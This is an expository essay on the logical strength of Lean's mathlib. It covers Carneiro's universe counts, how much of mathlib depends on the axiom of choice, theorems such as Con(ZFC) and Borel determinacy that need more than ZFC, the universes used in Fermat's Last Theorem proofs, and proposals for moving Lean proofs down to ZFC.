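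The formula for id is u, because its type mentions Sort u. A declaration that uses id at level v + 2 has a formula of at least v + 2, which becomes 2 when v is 0. A theorem about four types in four different universes would not push the count up to 4, a possibility Buzzard had asked about, because all four parameters become 0. The count rises only when a declaration uses another one at a higher level than its own parameters.

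The highest universe used in Lean 3's core library was Sort 3, which only one declaration reached. The highest used in mathlib was Sort 4, which is Type 3. Carneiro concluded that compiling mathlib requires Type 3, or that mathlib "can be translated to work in ZFC with 4 inaccessible cardinals", one for each universe from Type 0 to Type 3.

For mathlib, the program happened to print a technical lemma in measure theory that seemed to Buzzard unrelated to universes. A very large number of declarations were at the same level. Carneiro narrowed them down to the 56 that do not depend on any other declaration at that level. Some of these concern ordinals or the tree model of set theory, where large universes are unsurprising. But about a third are elementary facts about finite sums and products, including finsum_mem_empty, which states that a sum over the empty set is 0.

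### How an empty sum reaches Type 3

Carneiro traced this lemma through its dependencies. In the table, the numbers in braces are the levels at which each declaration uses the next.

| Declaration | What it does | Highest universe involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| finsum_mem_empty.{0 0} | States that the empty sum is 0 | Type 0 |
| finsum.{0 1} | Defines sums with finitely many nonzero terms | Type 0 |
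| set.finite.to_finset.{1} | Turns a set known to be finite into one that Lean can sum over | Type 1 |
| set.finite.fintype.{1} | Supplies the elements of the finite set | Type 1 |
| set.has_coe_to_sort.{1} | Lets one use a set as if it were a type | Type 1 |
| has_coe_to_sort.mk.{2 3} | Builds the rule that permits this | Type 2 |
| out_param.{4} | Returns its argument unchanged | Type 3 |

The rise from Type 0 to Type 1 comes from a choice of notation. To add up the numbers below 5, mathlib sums over every natural number n and then over every proof of n < 5. There is one proof if n is below 5 and none otherwise, so the sum counts each number below 5 exactly once. finsum must therefore accept a proposition as an index. The set operations inside finsum accept only types from Type 0 upward, so finsum wraps the index in plift, which raises anything by exactly one universe. This raises a proposition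 to Type 0, as intended, but it also raises ℕ from Type 0 to Type 1. Carneiro considered a wrapper that would raise only propositions, but it would not have worked because Lean's arithmetic of levels could not match the level of its output to the level the set operations require.

Lean uses Type 2 when it treats a set as a type. The rule for this must name the universe that the resulting type belongs to, which here is Type 1. Because Type 1 appears in the rule as an object, it must have a type, which is Type 2.

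The last increase comes from out_param, an identity function that marks an argument for Lean to infer. Here the argument is Type 2. Applying even an identity function requires stating its argument's type, and the type of Type 2 is Type 3.

Nothing in this chain requires larger sets. Carneiro showed how easily levels accumulate by writing a one-line definition that wraps the proposition "true" in five nested identity functions, with Type 3 among their arguments. Rewriting can also remove levels. When he replaced the set-as-type rule with a direct definition of the type of a set's elements, the formula for set.finite.fintype fell from u + 3 to u + 1.

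Mathlib's contributors had little reason to make such changes. Yury Kudryashov, who had proposed the sums over propositions, asked whether anyone cared about the extra universe, and Commelin valued the notation more. Anne Baanen had never met anyone who doubted three inaccessible cardinals. Buzzard did care, because he had told set theorists that all of this obviously works in ZFC. In this example, the universe count mostly reflects how people like to write Lean.

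### The Lean 4 figure

Carneiro wrote his program for Lean 3, and the community then moved mathlib to Lean 4. In May 2025, Buzzard said in Hanson's discussion about consistency strength that he still knew of no Lean 4 version. Hanson (2025) asked about universes again that December in *How often is equality of types used in Mathlib?*, and Mirek Olšák, who had been working on the problem with Carneiro, reported that a "preliminary analysis" by Carneiro had found at most 5 universes.

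Olšák did not say whether the five include Prop. If they do, the highest is Sort 4, as in 2021; otherwise it is now Sort 5. Hanson asked about the different figures seen over the years, and Carneiro explained that mathlib had changed between Lean 3 and Lean 4. Even if the highest is Sort 5, the construction in the previous section needs at most seven universes to prove that everything mathlib's fragment proves about numbers is true.

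The number could still grow. Hanson (2026), in *API for 'multiverse' metatheorems?*, asked whether there was any reason to think it would not. Olšák, who still referred to "Mathlib's 5 universes" that February, saw no problem with people adding a few more "for convenience / ignorance".

Olšák's main example is Nat.card, which gives the number of elements of a type if it is finite and 0 if it is infinite. Of all the increases behind it, one has a mathematical reason:

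- Nat.card turns the type into a cardinal and compares it with ℵ₀, the size of ℕ. In Lean, a cardinal is a class of types that all have the same size, so the cardinals of types in Type 0 form a type in Type 1.
- Basic facts about Nat.card rely on a lemma that every natural number, taken as a cardinal, is less than ℵ₀. The proof of the lemma restates this as "the next cardinal after n is at most ℵ₀".
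- The next cardinal after n is the smallest of all the larger ones, so one has to know that every collection of cardinals has a smallest member.
- To compare two sets, one can use Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to pair off their elements as far as possible. The set that runs out first is the smaller. Mathlib does this for a whole collection of cardinals at once.

This last step is not allowed in ZFC as it stands, because Zorn's lemma applies to sets and the collection may be as large as the class of all cardinals, which is too big to be a set. The step is allowed in Lean, where the collection is an ordinary object in Type 1. Olšák describes the argument as "quite nontrivially outside ZFC".

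Hanson disagreed and pointed out that the same proof works if Type 0 and Type 1 contain only types below certain sizes, which ZFC proves exist. Carneiro and Olšák accepted that ZFC can prove the theorem, but said it would be hard to show this automatically, since a program would have to discover that this use of Zorn's lemma produces nothing larger than a power set. So even the increase with a mathematical reason does not show that the theorem needs an inaccessible cardinal.

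The remaining increases are technical, and Carneiro called them "facepalm moments". One comes from Lean.Data.AC.Variable, a data type that Lean's automation uses when it rearranges sums and products. It stores an item from Sort u but belongs to Sort (u + 1). Putting it in Sort u would make it a proposition instead of data when u = 0, and Lean's level formulas cannot make an exception for that one case.

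Recursion also makes Lean use higher universes. Olšák's example is a function f from ℕ to Type 0, where f(0) is the type of integers and f(k + 1) is the type of functions from f(k) to Prop. In set theory, these are the integers, their power set, the power set of that, and so on. Lean translates the recursion into a general-purpose function with a hidden argument called a motive, which gives the type of the result for each input. For f, that type is always Type 0, so the motive is a function from ℕ to Type 1, and the type of such functions is in Type 2. Ordinary recursion on numbers uses the same machinery. Hanson ran a tool on the proof that addition of natural numbers is commutative and found higher universes there too.

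Type classes also contribute. Lean uses them to record facts such as "the ordinals are partially ordered" so that it can find them automatically. The record for the ordinals stores their order relation as a single object. Set theory can describe that relation by a formula but cannot treat it as an object, because the ordinals form a proper class.

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that Lean inserts 74.2 percent of the dependencies between declarations automatically, so authors do not see them in the source code. The second most cited declaration, with 69,580 uses, is reflexivity of equality, which says that everything equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem is not among the top hundred. Since a theorem's level is the maximum over everything it depends on, one widely used piece of infrastructure at a high level can raise the levels of thousands of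 theorems that have nothing to do with universes.

### What the bound leaves open

Carneiro calls the number a "boring upper bound". Four or five universes are enough for mathlib as written, but its proofs may not make real use of them. A proof that mentions Type 3 only to apply an identity function gets the same count as one that builds a model of set theory with three inaccessible cardinals there.

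Counting more strictly is difficult because every universe in Lean belongs to the next one and to no other. If Lean's universes ended at Type 3, Type 3 would have no type. The function out_param.{4} would still have a type, Type 3 → Type 3, but that type would not have one. Carneiro's program avoids the problem by checking only the type and value of each declaration. If it also required every type to have a type, the count would never end.

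The program's count therefore also differs slightly from the count that a kernel with a universe limit would give, an idea Carneiro later raised in the discussion Rute started. With the limit at Sort 4, that kernel would reject out_param.{4}, because checking its type involves working out that Sort 4 belongs to Sort 5. So the figure of four inaccessibles is best taken as accurate to within about one.

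Carneiro would prefer to keep the upper universes but allow fewer constructions in them, for instance by excluding inductive types. A proof would then count as using a universe only if it built something substantial in it, so identity functions would not count.

Changing how Lean's universes work would probably help less. Rocq's universes are cumulative, meaning that a type also belongs to every universe above its own. In a discussion that Chambert-Loir (2024) began in *Universes*, Bas Spitters raised the possibility that finsum might not need its wrapper under this rule. Carneiro doubted that cumulativity would reduce universe use in Lean. He wants to analyze the existing proofs more precisely so that he can mark more of them as "not really using universes at all".

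### What Lean's axiom list measures

The axiom list that Lean prints for a theorem doesn't show which universes the theorem uses. Universes come with Lean's rules, so a theorem that uses Type 17 can have the same list as one about small numbers. In a discussion that Boldt started with *What can we prove* (2025), Hanson said it is misleading to describe a theorem with an empty list as proved without axioms, since one could just as well rename all the axioms of Peano arithmetic "rules".

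Lean's standard library has three axioms: propositional extensionality, an axiom for forming quotients, and choice. According to Brasca and Clemente's *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (2026), constructive mathematicians can accept the first two but not choice.

In *gonzalgo*, Gonzalez (2026) measured how much of mathlib depends on the axiom of choice. His program extracts a graph of 790,171 declarations and about 30 million dependencies, keeping those in a theorem's statement separate from those in its proof. It then traces the graph back from the axiom to find the theorems that depend on it. Of 532,605 theorems, 324,808 (61.0 percent) do. Only 144 entry points invoke the axiom directly, and everything else that depends on it does so through them. For example, Int.mem_box, a lemma about the integers, depends on a helper lemma that Lean generated, which depends on a definition that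 treats every proposition as decidable, which depends on the axiom.

Other counts give different shares:

| Count | What it covers | Total | Share that depends on choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gonzalez | Theorems in mathlib and the libraries it builds on | 532,605 | 61.0% |
| Gonzalez | Theorems in mathlib alone | 437,429 | 66.6% |
| Brasca | Declarations in mathlib and various dependencies | about 704,000 | about 55% |
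| Mendoza-Smith | Declarations | 471,260 | 36.4% |
| Mendoza-Smith | Theorems with a recorded proof of 2 to 200 tactic steps | 42,355 | 73.5% |

Gonzalez's two figures are consistent, because Lean's own libraries depend on choice less than mathlib does, and including the three largest lowers the share to about 62 percent. His totals are well above the official ones. Mathlib's statistics page listed 281,979 theorems in July 2026, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026), and the helper lemmas that Lean generates probably account for most of the difference. Brasca, who posted his figure in the discussion that Lau began, counted definitions as well as theorems, which may explain why his share is somewhat lower.

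*Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports that 36 percent of all declarations depend on choice, a figure that is harder to explain. Gonzalez describes a mistake that would make such a figure too low. In Lean 4.32, the obvious command for reading a declaration's value returns nothing for theorems, so a program that relies on it analyzes only their statements, not their proofs. It is unknown whether a similar mistake affected Mendoza-Smith's count. In his data, too, few theorems use the axiom directly. Of the 31,144 recorded theorems that depend on choice, 30 invoke it themselves, and more than half are three or four steps away from it.

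The number of entry points is less informative than the share. As Gonzalez points out, one could route every use of choice through a single lemma, or copy that lemma into every proof that uses it. Switching between the two would greatly change the number of entry points, but the same theorems would depend on the axiom.

Gonzalez gives 13.1 percent of all theorems as a ceiling on how many could stop depending on choice. These are the 69,571 theorems whose proofs depend on choice although their statements do not. The other 255,000 or so theorems that depend on choice mention something in their statements whose definition already uses it. A new proof cannot remove that dependence, but a new definition could. Brasca's first example of a needless dependence is Fin.fintype, the definition that records that the type of numbers below n is finite. Avoiding choice there is mathematically trivial, yet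 every theorem that mentions Fin.fintype in its statement falls outside Gonzalez's 13.1 percent. The ceiling therefore applies only if mathlib keeps its present definitions.

Tactics can also make proofs depend on choice needlessly. The tactic omega, which proves facts about linear arithmetic, inserted a classical assumption into six helper lemmas without checking whether a constructive one was available. As a result, even the fact that a − b = 0 exactly when a ≤ b, for natural numbers with subtraction cut off at 0, could depend on choice. Gonzalez found 280 declarations that depended on choice only through replaceable assumptions of this kind, and traced 276 of them to omega. He rewrote all 280 proofs and submitted them to the kernel, which accepted 276 and confirmed 275 as free of choice. Those 275 are less than 0.1% of the theorems that depend on the axiom. The tactic grind is worse for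 constructive work because it always argues by contradiction. Brasca and Clemente could not use it, since excluded middle contradicts the geometry they were formalizing.

Dependence on choice is therefore a poor measure of logical strength. Most of this dependence in Lean comes from ordinary classical reasoning. In set.mm, the main library of the proof assistant Metamath, excluded middle is part of the basic logic, and Gonzalez finds that only 1.22 percent of the library's 47,621 theorems depend on choice. A Lean proof that avoids choice can still be logically strong, as Carneiro's choice-free proof of Con(ZF) shows.

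No one appears to have published a count of the universe levels used in the Lean proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026. People who check such proofs tend to check their axioms. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026), which addresses the growing number of AI-generated proofs, describes an automatic test that fixes the expected axiom list for each of 56 declarations. A proof could use several universe levels and still pass. A proof that builds on mathlib also inherits the levels of every lemma it uses, so Carneiro's program could report Type 3 for an AI-written proof about small finite sets.

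## Which theorems need more than ZFC, and whether the rest can be moved down to it

Carneiro's universe counts are upper bounds on the strength that mathlib's theorems need. Establishing a lower bound requires showing that some weaker theory cannot prove the theorem. Logicians have done this for only a few formalized theorems, most of them about set theory itself. People who have studied the question expect ZFC to be enough for nearly everything else in mathlib, but it is hard to get a program to confirm this.

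### Theorems with a proven lower bound

Con(ZFC) is the simplest example of a theorem beyond ZFC. Mathlib contains the tree model of set theory, and *ZFLean* (Trélat and Pouillat, 2026) notes that this model satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, including choice. Since ZFC has a model, it is consistent. ZFC also cannot prove Con(ZF), which Carneiro proved in Lean. ZFC can prove Gödel's result that if ZF is consistent then so is ZFC, so if it proved Con(ZF), it would also prove Con(ZFC).

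Some theorems imply Con(ZFC) without appearing to. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so any theorem of the form "ZFC does not prove φ" implies that ZFC is consistent. As an example, Trélat and Pouillat mention Han and van Doorn's Lean proof that ZFC does not settle the continuum hypothesis. Set theorists usually state this result as "if ZFC is consistent, then it neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis", which takes very little logical strength to prove. The Lean version omits the condition, so it cannot be proved in ZFC.

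Borel determinacy is a theorem of ZFC, but it needs far more of ZFC than most mathematics does. It concerns games in which two players take turns forever, choosing members of a set A. Player 0 wins if the infinite sequence they produce belongs to a payoff set P, and otherwise player 1 wins. The game is determined if one of them has a winning strategy. One can use the axiom of choice to construct undetermined games even when the only moves are 0 and 1. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that every game with a Borel payoff set is determined. A set is Borel if it can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions.

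Harvey Friedman had shown a few years earlier that any proof of Borel determinacy would need uncountably many iterations of the power set operation. The iteration starts with ℕ and takes power sets repeatedly through the infinite ordinals, collecting everything so far at each limit. If a theory allows this only up to some fixed countable ordinal, determinacy for sufficiently complicated Borel games yields a model of that theory, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory cannot prove Borel determinacy. HOL allows only finitely many iterations, so it cannot prove the theorem, and neither can Zermelo's set theory. Yet for games on ℕ, the theorem is only about sets of natural numbers, since one can code each strategy and each Borel set as such a set.

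Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, gives a proof of about 5,000 lines that closely follows a later proof by Martin. Before this, nobody had formalized determinacy for any class of games beyond the closed ones. The proof shows where the power sets come in:

1. If P is closed, player 0 can lose only by reaching some finite position after which the loss is certain. If player 1 has no winning strategy, player 0 can always avoid positions from which player 1 could force a win, and so never reaches a certain loss.
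2. One can replace a closed game with a larger game in which the first two moves settle who wins. With the first move, player 0 also announces a quasi-strategy, a rule that may permit several moves at each position. Player 1 answers with either a finite continuation that obeys the rule and makes player 1's victory certain, or a quasi-strategy that is sure to lose. Both players must then keep to what they announced. A winning strategy for the larger game gives one for the original game.
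3. If P is a union of countably many sets, one treats them in turn, enlarging the game each time, and takes the limit of the resulting sequence of games.
4. One repeats this along the construction of the Borel set.

A quasi-strategy is in effect a set of positions, so the second step replaces a set A of moves with one as large as the power set of A. The third step does this infinitely many times and leads to size ℶ_ω(A), where ℶ_α(A) is the size reached by iterating the power set α times from A. The fourth step leads to ℶ_α(A) for arbitrarily large countable ordinals α.

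In Lean, a move in the larger game is a pair of an old move and a tree of positions, and the type of such pairs is in the same universe as A. So the sets that give Borel determinacy its strength all fit in one universe, whereas the lemma that an empty sum is 0 reaches Type 3. Manthe points out that Lean does not prove determinacy for analytic sets, the next class after the Borel sets, unless Lean is inconsistent. Lean's axioms also don't determine how large its universes are. In *Type 0 contains a universe* (Lau, 2025), Carneiro explains that Type 0 need not contain a type of inaccessible size, but that if large enough cardinals exist, Lean also has models in which every universe is a Mahlo cardinal, which is much larger than the first inaccessible.

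The consistency proof for New Foundations (NF), the set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, may need about as much strength as Borel determinacy. *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent* (Holmes, 2015) introduces NF through simple type theory, which has individuals, sets of individuals, sets of those sets, and so on. Anything provable about one type is also provable about all the higher types. Quine therefore dropped the type labels and let a formula define a set whenever the labels could be put back consistently. The formula "x is not a member of x", which would define the set in Russell's paradox, doesn't qualify because x would need two labels at once. The formula "x = x" can be labeled consistently, so NF has a set of all sets.

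Ernst Specker proved in 1954 that NF refutes the axiom of choice, so NF proves there are infinite sets. This makes NF at least as strong as Mac Lane set theory, which has the same strength as HOL. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove NF consistent.

An upper bound has to come from the proof. Holmes first showed that NF is consistent exactly when another theory is, in which each type acts as the power set of every lower type. Ordinary sets cannot behave like this, because types 1 and 2 would both be as large as the power set of type 0, yet type 2, as the power set of type 1, would have to be larger than type 1. Holmes therefore builds a model that leaves out many sets. Hanson recalls Holmes's estimate that the proof works in ZFC without Replacement, plus the axiom that ℶ_{ω₁} exists, where ω₁ is the first uncountable ordinal, and finds this plausible. The same theory should be enough for Borel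 determinacy on ℕ, since ℶ_{ω₁} is the limit of the sizes that Martin's proof uses. If Holmes is right, Con(NF) lies between HOL and ZFC in strength, and Sky Wilshaw's Lean proof uses a universe only for convenience.

### The universes in Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. No one has shown that proving it requires axioms anywhere near as strong as those its proofs use. *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016) surveys known results about theories far weaker than Peano arithmetic. One of them, T₂⁰, has induction for only the simplest formulas and does not prove the case n = 3. Another very weak theory proves the theorem for some even exponents, such as 4, 6 and 10.

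The suspicion that the theorem needs more than ZFC came from étale cohomology, which Wiles's proof uses to attach algebraic invariants to equations. In the discussion that Hanson began, Buzzard explains that one can define a cohomology group as a limit over all the ways to cover a space, but there may be too many covers to form a set. Grothendieck took the limit anyway, which put the group one universe higher. Two decades before Wiles's paper, Deligne showed that a limit over a suitable set of covers gives the same answer, and that everything one wants to do with the groups still works at this smaller size. Buzzard says Deligne did this to convince mathematicians that the proof of the Weil conjectures, which also used étale cohomology, worked in ZFC.

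McLarty (2011), *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic*, keeps Grothendieck's large structures but reduces the logical strength they require. It proves the theorems of EGA and SGA, the volumes in which Grothendieck and colleagues rebuilt algebraic geometry, without going beyond sets of numbers, sets of sets of numbers, and so on through the finite levels. This is the HOL rung of the ladder. McLarty notes that the tools themselves need at least this much strength, because they include a category that behaves like the category of sets, and the existence of even one such category with an infinite object already has this strength. *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023) concludes that McLarty has removed the appearance that the theorem depends on anything beyond ZFC. It adds that number theorists, including Grothendieck, had always believed one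 could avoid universes with enough effort.

Particular theorems can be proved in weaker systems than the general tools require. McLarty later recovered part of the machinery in second-order arithmetic. Angus Macintyre has argued that Fermat's Last Theorem can be proved in Peano arithmetic by replacing each infinite object in the existing proof with a good enough finite approximation. Timothy Chow, who describes the argument in Hanson's discussion, finds it convincing but calls it heuristic, since nobody has carried out the replacement in full. He also suspects that many people who ask about Peano arithmetic want to know whether the theorem has an elementary proof. Few people would call Macintyre's proof elementary, even though it would use only whole numbers.

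Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has increased the assumptions used to prove it. When Buzzard confirmed in 2025 that Wiles had not used universes, Carneiro was disappointed, because he had hoped that analyzing a Lean proof would answer an open question about whether the theorem can be proved without them. Buzzard replied that in Lean "I'm putting them back in!" His project follows a modern version of the proof that avoids étale cohomology, but it assumes that certain Galois representations exist, and the only known construction of these in the generality he needs uses étale cohomology.

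Anthropic's AI model Claude finished a Lean proof before Buzzard did. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard compiled the code and ran a checking tool on it, and he confirms in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof is complete. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's original argument instead of the modern version. Its main argument covers prime exponents from 17 upward, and an earlier formalization of the theorem for "regular" primes covers the smaller ones.

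Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, notes that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, but this doesn't show how many universes it uses. Because Lean and ZFC with finitely many inaccessibles prove the same arithmetic statements, the Lean proof guarantees a proof in that set theory, but not in ZFC alone. Asher's comparison with the original papers suggests that parts of the Lean proof are closer to arithmetic. The exposition that Claude followed defines a modular elliptic curve through maps and equivalences between geometric objects. In the Lean version, a curve is modular if the coefficients of a certain modular form match numbers computed from the curve at almost every prime. Some general theorems also appear only in the special case that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. The code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib, so checking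 whether the whole proof fits in ZFC would require a program.

### Replacing universes with smaller sets

Buzzard once assumed that such a program would be easy to write because he thought of Type 0 as the class of all sets, which would make a Lean proof a ZFC proof in different notation. But he points out that Lean lets one choose a well-ordering of Type 0, whereas ZFC lets one choose a well-ordering of a set, such as the real numbers, but not of the class of all sets. Carneiro adds that even the definition of a group involves a function from Type 0 to types, and ZFC has no functions defined on every set, only formulas that behave like functions.

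Carneiro interprets Type 0 as a set. The easy choice is a set whose size is an inaccessible cardinal. The alternative is an "almost-universe", which ZFC proves to exist but which lacks some of a universe's closure properties, so one must check that nothing constructed in the proof is too large for it. Hanson points out that an inaccessible combines two closure properties, and that ZFC proves there are many cardinals with either one.

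| Sizes below the cardinal are closed under | Name | Example | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power sets | Strong limit | ℶ_ω, the limit of ℕ, its power set, the power set of that, and so on | The union of that whole series |
| Unions of a small number of small sets | Regular | ℵ₁, the first uncountable cardinal | The power set of ℕ |
| Both, for an uncountable cardinal | Inaccessible | None that ZFC proves to exist | Nothing that Lean's rules can build from small types |

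Hanson suspects that many proofs need only one property at each place where they use a universe. Lean has a single series of universes, so if one part of a proof needs power sets and another needs unions, both demands fall on the same universe, and it has to be inaccessible. He proposes to separate them again in four steps:

1. Give each type in the proof its own universe variable, even types such as ℕ that normally have a fixed level, and keep only the relations between levels that type checking requires.
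2. Record which operations on types the proof uses at each level.
3. Find that most levels need to be closed under only a few operations.
4. Rewrite the proof with smaller sets at those levels.

The first two steps are programming tasks. Hanson calls the third "the most questionable part". He has carried it out by hand for the argument about cardinals behind Nat.card, which works if Type 0 contains the types smaller than ℶ_ω and Type 1 those smaller than ℶ_{ω+ω}. Carneiro agrees that a program should ideally give this answer. But the Lean proof also contains types of functions whose output type varies with the input, and because of these a simple program would require the level to be regular as well.

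Olšák raises a deeper difficulty. A checker must accept some functions that come down from Type 1 and reject others, but it detects only that they come from there. The successor function, which gives the next cardinal after a given one, is harmless. But the same universe contains functions that grow much faster, such as the one that sends each number n to the smallest ordinal α such that V_α satisfies the first n instances of Replacement and all the other axioms of ZFC. For any particular n, ZFC proves that such an ordinal exists. Lean proves this for all n at once, which ZFC cannot do if it is consistent, because the general statement implies Con(ZFC). The checker must therefore reject this function. Hanson still thinks one might choose the bounds as the analysis proceeds, instead of fixing them in advance.

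Olšák would at first leave such cases aside and return to Buzzard's idea of treating Type 0 as the class of all sets. His program would track which objects in Type 1 a formula can define, and simplify terms that are in high universes only because of Lean's bookkeeping. It would then report the first places where a proof really goes beyond ZFC.

### Approximate universes from forcing

Hanson also proposes a way to get a series of almost-universes at once, adapting a trick that model theorists use to imitate inaccessible cardinals. Let κ be a cardinal large enough that the objects in the theorem belong to H_κ, the collection of sets that have fewer than κ members, whose members have fewer than κ members, and so on. Let U_n be H_(κ⁺ⁿ), where κ⁺ⁿ is the nth cardinal after κ.

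ZFC does not determine how many cardinals lie between κ and the size of its power set, so the power set of a member of U_n could be far outside U_{n+1}. Forcing, Paul Cohen's method for adding new sets to a model of set theory, can fix this. It produces an extension in which each power set from κ upward is as small as possible, so taking the power set n times, starting from κ, gives a set of size exactly κ⁺ⁿ. Statements whose quantifiers range only over members of sets in H_κ are true in the extension exactly when they are true in the original universe of sets. A theorem about small enough objects that is proved in the extension therefore holds in the original universe too.

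Hanson compares how the two kinds of universe handle functions. Suppose A is in U_n and B assigns to each x in A a set in U_m. Consider the set of functions that send each x to a member of B(x):

```
Real universes:         the set of functions is in U_max(n, m)
Approximate universes:  the set of functions is in U_max(n+1, m)
```

For n above 0, the approximate universes are also closed under forming well-founded trees, the main ingredient of inductive types. The only loss is that forming functions out of a set can raise the level by one. Hanson also shows that some step like forcing is necessary, because no sequence of cardinals has these properties if there are no inaccessibles and every infinite cardinal has exactly one cardinal between it and the size of its power set.

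The construction of the U_n works in ZFC, but nobody has shown that mathlib's proofs still work under the weaker rule for functions, and Hanson is "not that hopeful about this working in practice". A proof that takes power sets three times can use three more levels. The earlier function f on ℕ, whose value at k + 1 is the power set of its value at k, is harder to handle. In Lean all its values are in Type 0, but here each value is one level above the last, so no single U_n contains them all. Borel determinacy has the same problem on a larger scale.

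### Universes that reflect the truth

Solomon Feferman proposed using a set V_κ that resembles the universe of all sets. His proposal adds to ZFC a name κ for an otherwise unspecified ordinal and, for each formula, the axiom that the formula is true of members of V_κ exactly when it is true of them with its quantifiers restricted to V_κ. A theorem proved in V_κ about small objects, meaning members of V_κ, then holds for all sets, and vice versa.

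Unlike the other proposals, Feferman's comes with a complete proof that it adds no strength. Any proof in the extended theory uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and for any finite number of them, the reflection theorem of ZFC gives an ordinal that does what they require of κ. So if the extended theory proves a statement that does not mention κ, ZFC proves it too. This is possible because the extended theory proves separately that V_κ satisfies each axiom of ZFC, but never proves the single statement that V_κ satisfies all of them, which would imply Con(ZFC).

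Hanson doubts that these universes suit type theory. κ may be the limit of a short sequence of smaller ordinals. That sequence is a function from a small set into V_κ, but the union of its values is κ, which is too large to be a member of V_κ. Feferman's axioms guarantee closure only for families that a formula defines, so they do not apply to this sequence. Set theorists can keep track of which families are definable, but Lean does not make this distinction. Any function from a small type to Type 0 counts as a family, and its union and product must be in Type 0. A translation would therefore need a way to exclude functions whose unions or products fall outside the universe. Hanson adds that the smaller of two Feferman universes need not look special from inside the larger.

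### Bounding the functions

In *Can ZFC model restricted Lean?*, Olšák (2025) looks for a rule that does this. He starts with a version of Lean that has no axiom of choice and no inductive types, except perhaps ℕ, and asks whether ZFC can model it. The idea is that functions should not be able to grow very fast without recursion along arbitrary well-founded orders or a way to extract an object from a proof that exactly one exists.

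Suppose Type 0 is V_{ω₁}, which contains every set of countable rank, meaning every set that can be reached from the empty set in a countable number of rounds of taking power sets. V_{ω₁} has an uncountable member X that is large enough for some function f on X to take every V_α with α countable and α > 0 as a value. The product of these values is too large for V_{ω₁}, so the model must exclude f. It can do so directly by allowing only functions from X that are members of V_{ω₁}. But let g be the function from Type 0 to Type 0 that agrees with f on members of X and leaves every other set unchanged. If the model allows g, applying it to the members of X gives f again.

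Olšák's remedy is to allow a function from Type 0 to Type 0 only if there is a function φ on the countable ordinals such that inputs of rank below α always give outputs of rank below φ(α). This excludes g. The members of X all have rank below some countable α, so such a φ would keep the ranks of f's values below φ(α), but those ranks have no countable bound.

The rule works for functions from Type 0 to Type 0. Functions that take such functions as inputs need more complicated bounds, and with each universe the bounds become objects of a higher kind. Olšák wrote a candidate definition in Lean, and Carneiro verified in Lean that it correctly excludes one function. Neither has proved that the bounded functions form a model. Carneiro also asked how the definition would handle types that depend on values, which are everywhere in Lean. He had noted that a bounding argument handles such types in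 the proof assistant PVS, but Olšák replied that PVS doesn't have universes, which make the problem harder.

Even a full proof would cover only the reduced Lean. Most of mathlib's theorems depend on the axiom of choice, and many use inductive types more complicated than ℕ, so one would still have to extend the model or rewrite the proofs. Olšák thinks some forms of choice would be harmless, since the danger comes from using choice to name a very large set.

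Mathematicians can also do part of the work by hand. Joël Riou has been adding general results to mathlib of the form "if the maps between any two objects of a category fit in a smaller universe, then so do various constructions on the category". These results are the Lean counterpart of Deligne's argument, but Buzzard warns that applying them to a given proof takes real mathematical work.

Proving a theorem inside mathlib's model of ZFC does not show that ZFC proves it. Trélat and Pouillat have built a library for working in this model, with set-theoretic versions of the integers, the rationals and functions. They note that their results are Lean theorems about one model, not derivations in ZFC. The model satisfies Separation for every property that Lean can express, and Replacement for every function, including those that no formula of set theory defines.

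### Why no translation can cover everything

Inaccessibles cannot always be removed from the proof of a theorem that does not mention them. Con(ZFC) mentions only numbers, and ZFC with one inaccessible proves it, but ZFC cannot. Carneiro gave this example in Hanson's discussion after Fernando Chu suggested that such a removal must always be possible. Chu had read a theorem about universes like Feferman's as a theorem about real ones.

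The form of a theorem also doesn't show whether it can be proved in ZFC. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers a, b, c and n with n > 2 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Con(ZFC) is the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. Both are claims that every instance passes a check a computer can carry out. Hanson points out that this similarity is awkward for anyone who wants to treat the two differently. If a method turned every Lean proof of a statement of this form into a ZFC proof, it would do so for Lean's proof of Con(ZFC), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. A correct method must therefore examine the proof and must sometimes fail.

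Suppose ZFC is consistent. Then any program that checks whether ZFC proves a given Lean theorem will give a wrong answer or no answer for some theorems. For each computer program p, consider the sentence "ZFC is consistent or p halts". Lean proves all these sentences because it proves that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves such a sentence exactly when ZFC together with "ZFC is inconsistent" proves that p halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every p.

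Olšák still thinks that almost all the mathematics in Lean can be done in ZFC, except for niche results such as the consistency of ZFC itself. If so, some V_α that ZFC proves to exist would be enough for each proof, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms. The difficulty is finding the right α automatically.

### How low the classified theorems fall

Reverse mathematics suggests how far below ZFC the answers might be. Most of the theorems it has classified fall into five classes, which correspond to the five systems in the table. All five systems are parts of Z₂, and each proves everything that the systems above it in the table prove.

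| System | What it adds | A typical theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RCA₀ | The base theory, with the sets of numbers that a program can compute | A continuous function that changes sign has a zero |
| WKL₀ | An infinite path through every infinite tree of 0s and 1s | A continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum |
| ACA₀ | A set for each property that quantifies only over numbers | Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence |
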